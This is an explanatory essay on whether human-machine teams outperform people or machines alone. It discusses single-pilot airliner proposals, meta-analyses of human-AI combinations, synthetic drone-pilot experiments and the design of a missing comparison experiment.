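Aircraft manufacturers proposed relying heavily on automation as a partner so that airliners could fly with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned a study of the proposal from a group led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. The group reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, the same level of safety as with two pilots at the controls could not be sufficiently demonstrated.

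The main worries were about the pilots. The lone pilot might become incapacitated or drowsy, and would have nobody to cross-check her actions. She would also have to leave her seat to use the toilet. The resting pilot might still be groggy when he was called back in an emergency. If he needed five minutes to return and become fully alert, an airliner flying at 240 metres per second would travel 72 kilometres in that time.

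Autopilots have held course and altitude in cruise for decades, but the second pilot also notices when a colleague is struggling, questions a doubtful entry and takes over without a long briefing. A machine that replaced that pilot for part of the flight would need to do these things reliably enough to support a safety case. EASA has turned its attention to "smart cockpit" technology that could first make two-pilot flights safer.

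## Do human-machine teams perform better?

The single-pilot study compared one pilot and a machine with two pilots. Supporters of human-machine teaming usually make a broader claim, that a person and a machine do better together. Whether that is true depends on the comparison, which could be with:

- the person alone
- the stronger of the two partners alone
- the same machine under ordinary supervision.

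Suppose a drone films objects in a river, and the rescue service needs to know which of them are people. A responder alone is right 80 percent of the time, the software alone 90 percent, and the two together 86 percent. The pair does better than the responder but worse than the software, so the service would make fewer mistakes by using the software alone. The third comparison is with an arrangement in which the responder only watches the software's decisions and cancels those she thinks are wrong. These figures don't cover that arrangement, which might be right 84 percent of the time, making teaming better, or 89 percent, making teaming worse.

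The third comparison matters most to a designer whose machine must have a responsible operator anyway, but it has the least evidence.

### From 86 percent to 98 percent

If the responder and the software make their mistakes independently, 100 objects divide up like this:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Responder right | 72 | 8 |
| Responder wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person and the software are both wrong about only 2 of the 100 objects, so a pair that always picked the correct answer when they disagreed would be right about 98. The actual pair is right about the 72 objects that both get right alone and 14 of the 26 on which they disagree. Tossing a coin would settle 13 of those disagreements correctly on average, and always siding with the software would settle 18.

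The responder can improve on the software only by overruling it. Each correct override adds a right answer and each mistaken one removes one, so the pair beats the software only if more than half of her overrides are correct. If she overrules it 12 times and is right 4 times, the score falls from 90 to 86.

She is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, so it is hard for her to know when to overrule the software. She needs some sign of which 8 they are, such as a low reliability score or a radio message that the boat crew has just thrown a buoy into the water. Without one, her best policy is to accept every answer, and the team then does no better than the software alone.

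Even a score of 98 is optimistic, because the same glare can cause both her and the machine to make mistakes. If both are wrong about 8 objects, the best possible score falls to 92, and she is right in only 2 of their 14 disagreements. A second opinion therefore helps most when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes.

Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, identify 24 factors that affect how well humans and AI perform together, and find that these factors influence one another, often in non-linear ways. A designer who improves one factor therefore can't assume that joint performance will improve in proportion.

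### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on the first two comparisons. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In the table, a positive Hedges' g means the combination performed better.

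| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better partner, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better partner, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better partner, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better partner, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

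On average, the combinations passed the first test and failed the second. People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = .006). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in the routine parts.

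Which partner was stronger mattered even more. One group of researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Percentage correct | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

If the mistakes were independent, the pairs settled about 60 percent of their disagreements correctly on hotel reviews and about 86 percent on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If this plausible hypothesis is right, then as a machine improves and outperforms more of its operators, they become more likely to make its decisions worse.

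The average is a poor guide to any particular system, because 97.7 percent of the variation between results reflected something other than sampling error. The test is also slightly harsh on teams, because luck helps determine which partner scores higher in an experiment, and choosing the better one afterwards overstates its ability a little.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference overall, although in some of the transparency experiments, showing the machine's reasons and uncertainty helped people reject bad plans. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore mostly concern in-the-loop approval and are weak evidence against letting both partners revise a plan. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22,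 but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations performed better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

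That last finding supports a central idea of teaming, but it is only an association, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in many ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage themselves. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so for more than nine tenths of them we can't tell whether the person was helping.

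Percentages correct also treat every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the software makes 100 mistakes and the pair makes 140. If 99 of the software's mistakes cause 1 unit of harm each and the other causes 1,000, the software causes 1,099 units in total. If the responder prevents the severe mistake and the pair's 140 mistakes each cause 1 unit, the pair causes only 140. In their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues make the same case for keeping people in high-stakes decisions when they can reduce rare but very harmful errors. The designer still has to measure whether a particular operator does prevent them.

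### Why flying is different

A responder who checks possible sightings does much the same work as the participants in these experiments, so the findings apply to her fairly directly. They apply less well to flying the drone.

In a typical decision task, the AI offers a complete answer, the person chooses, and the next case starts afresh. In continuous control, each action changes what happens next, so a count of correct choices doesn't show how much harm results. Many small mistakes can do little harm if they are corrected quickly. For example, a drone that turns the wrong way films the wrong riverbank, but its operator may notice and turn it back within seconds. A slow handoff can do a great deal of harm even if both partners eventually choose correctly.

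The 2024 analysis also left out jobs that one partner couldn't do alone, such as the rescue of the injured hiker. The drone and the ground crew would each fail alone, so the useful comparison is with another way of organising the same crew and drone, not with the team's stronger member.

### A synthetic pilot

Experiments on simulated drone crews more closely resemble control tasks. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulator in which a crew of three uses one drone to photograph targets, communicating by text chat. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

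The Air Force Research Laboratory built a synthetic pilot, a program modelled on human memory, attention and language. Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot and ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, an experimenter flew the aircraft and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
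|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of coordination, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The crews with the synthetic pilot scored about as well as the all-human novice crews (the difference between 293 and 249 was not significant). But the synthetic pilot flew worse than the novices, and its crews took good pictures less efficiently. They also volunteered less information and repeated their requests more often.

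The crews' results with the synthetic pilot overstate their performance in one respect. In four missions, about one in twelve, the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with the crew even when they sent clear and timely messages, and the researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically. This is reasonable in a study of coordination, but for a safety engineer the pilot's failure to respond is the most important result. Counting the four missions as zero would lower the crews' average to roughly 270.

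In 120 test runs with simple software agents as its crewmates, the program had averaged 889, above the human pilots' average. With human crewmates, the average was 608. A machine can therefore score well in tests with software agents and still be a poor crew member when it works with people.

People also had to adapt to the program. Because it had trouble with the many ways people write, the researchers gave the crews example messages in full sentences. It would probably not have recognised "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint "H-area". The examples removed much of the language problem, yet the crews still passed on too little information unprompted, so better language skills alone might not have fixed that.

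The expert pilot's crews scored 60 percent more than the novice crews, and they were the only crews whose mission scores improved with practice. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to timely exchange of information and suggest that a synthetic teammate that communicates the same way could train human crews. The experimenter was also an experienced pilot, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good communication from that of good flying. A follow-up study could separate them by giving the script to novices.

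### Mixed crews and all-human crews

The synthetic pilot took a person's place, so its crews show whether a machine can replace a crew member, not whether it can help a complete crew. The single-pilot proposal for airliners raises the same issue.

O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* summarises a review of 76 studies, which found that human-machine teams tended to perform worse than all-human ones. Machines were no more useful on hard tasks than on easy ones, and they needed to get better at anticipating what their teammates wanted. Training the humans and machines together helped consistently, and the quality of communication mattered more reliably than its quantity.

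The 76 studies are not fully independent, because 18 used the same drone simulator. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research relevant to ships controlled from shore, also reports that mixed teams coordinate poorly after unexpected events and have trouble reorganising. It draws on work with remotely piloted aircraft, so it is weaker confirmation than separate experiments at sea would be.

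Some human-machine teams perform better than all-human ones. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency-response task, and the mixed teams outscored the all-human ones. The paper also reports that people's sense of how well their team was thinking together did not predict its performance. A crew's satisfaction with its machine is therefore poor evidence that the machine improves performance.

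O'Neill also concludes that more autonomous machines tend to produce better outcomes. Many of the underlying experiments varied autonomy by having the machine take over more tasks, so the gain may come from automation rather than teamwork. The meta-analysis of degrees of automation found a similar gain in routine work but worse performance after failures. A more recent review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, finds that whether more autonomy helps or harms depends on how person and machine share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the person stays aware of the situation.

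### One machine or several

*A Systematic Literature Review on Human-Agent Teaming with Insights into Multi-Agent Interactions* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) separates teams with one software agent from teams with several. Teams with one agent had weaker teamwork than all-human teams, and their performance was mixed. Teams with several agents were better at allocating tasks, managing workload and coping with trouble when the stakes were high, but trust still needed improvement.

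This is promising for drone fleets, but the advantage need not come from teamwork. If each drone independently has a 10 percent chance of dropping out of a mission, all three drones in a team will drop out only 0.1 percent of the time. The team is therefore more resilient than a single drone even if its members never communicate.

One person also has to divide her attention among several machines, as the fan-out calculation shows. If a responder can handle four drones and the service gives her six, the drones' combined ability to allocate tasks has to make up for the attention she can't give them. A fair test would keep the number of drones the same and vary only how they coordinate with her.

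### Language models as teammates

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, might seem to overcome the synthetic pilot's main weakness. A current model would probably understand a misspelled waypoint, and a navigator could write to it in her own words.

Most of the evidence comes from work that isn't safety-critical. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. A strength of the study is that its participants were professionals doing their own jobs. But a pilot close to the ground may not have time to reject a bad suggestion and ask for another, as someone developing a product can.

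The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers generative AI much more widely, but it is also weak evidence about control tasks. Its first set of papers came partly from earlier reviews of education, software, creativity, medicine and office productivity, and a good average result across those fields can't show that a language model would warn a pilot in time.

A test with a drone crew would have to measure delay as well as understanding. If a model takes 4 seconds to compose a warning and the drone flies at 10 metres per second, the drone travels 40 metres before the warning appears, and the crew still has to read it. Researchers should also record what information the model offers without being asked. The synthetic pilot's crews received too little of this information, and the office agent that Qadri and colleagues studied shows that a fluent program can offer too much.

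An experiment could use a language model as the synthetic pilot, give the crews no example messages, and leave the missions unchanged. Its designers should count every mission in which the model stops responding.

### What a day in a simulator leaves out

All the research in O'Neill's review took place in laboratories, where newly formed student teams did simulated tasks with limited consequences. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier work and calls for standardised tests.

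Students may do worse than trained operators, which could make a machine look more useful than it is. But in the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online crowdwork sites tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so tests on casual participants may instead understate what professionals would gain. There is no simple way to estimate pilots' results from students' results.

Experiments in which a person secretly plays the machine have a further problem, because people behave differently when they believe their teammate is a program. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave every crew a human pilot but told half the crews that the pilot was synthetic. The crews told this made more suggestions to the pilot, reported less workload in later missions and liked the pilot more, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in coordination.

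The crews in the synthetic-pilot experiment met for a single seven-hour session, long enough to tire people but too short for the complacency and loss of skill that develop over months. Crews are also unlikely to encounter rare failures in that time. If a fault occurs once in 500 missions, a crew that flies five missions has a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and all thirty crews together have a 26 percent chance. Researchers therefore plant failures, but participants who have seen one soon expect another, while operators at work may have seen none for years.

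RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army on the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, illustrates how long good teams take to develop. In the best small units, soldiers recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and walk. The best staffs gradually learn their commander's style and needs. RAND expects the Army to borrow from civilian experience but to have to adapt it considerably.

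Software updates and personnel transfers can undo this kind of familiarity. A sergeant may spend months learning when a drone pauses and what its alerts leave out, and a single update can then change both. When a soldier transfers to another unit, the replacement has to learn how the drone behaves, and a drone that adapts to its users has to adjust to the replacement. An army could freeze the software before a deployment, or have each unit train with a new version before using it. Both take time, and freezing the software also delays bug fixes.

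### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare teaming with on-the-loop supervision when operators use the same machine. The transparency experiments and the work on adaptive automation are useful, but they vary single features of a machine and don't test teaming as a whole.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* comes fairly close to testing whether human-machine teams perform better. Each participant monitored four software agents that detected targets, and worked with them at four levels of autonomy. At the "consent" level, an agent marked the type of target and the person confirmed or changed it. At the "veto" level, the agent's mark stood unless the person changed it. The study therefore compares in-the-loop with on-the-loop control. Because none of the four levels adds joint planning or a model of the operator, the study can't show what teaming would contribute.

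The missing experiment on drone search would need three groups of trained responders, all using the same aircraft, vision software and route planner.

| Group | What the responders get |
|---|---|
| On the loop | A map, alerts and a cancel button, with the best display the designers can build |
| On the loop, with more information | The same, plus the planner's reasons, uncertainty and predictions |
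| Teaming | All of that, plus a plan that both sides can revise and alerts that adapt to the responder's response times |

The middle group is needed because a teaming interface usually shows more information than an ordinary one. Without that group, researchers could mistake the benefit of a better display for the benefit of joint planning. All three groups should train for the same amount of time. The researchers should also test the software searching alone to see whether any group does better.

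The researchers would measure routine searches and unexpected failures separately. They should weight each mistake by the harm it would cause, and set the weights before seeing the results.

The surprise failure would largely determine how many responders the experiment needs, because each responder can be truly surprised only once. If 30 percent of responders failed to recover under on-the-loop supervision and 15 percent under teaming, the researchers would need about 120 responders in each of the three groups, or 360 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One rescue service could not easily spare that many, but several could run the same scenario during their regular training, with the surprise failure on a different day for each crew.
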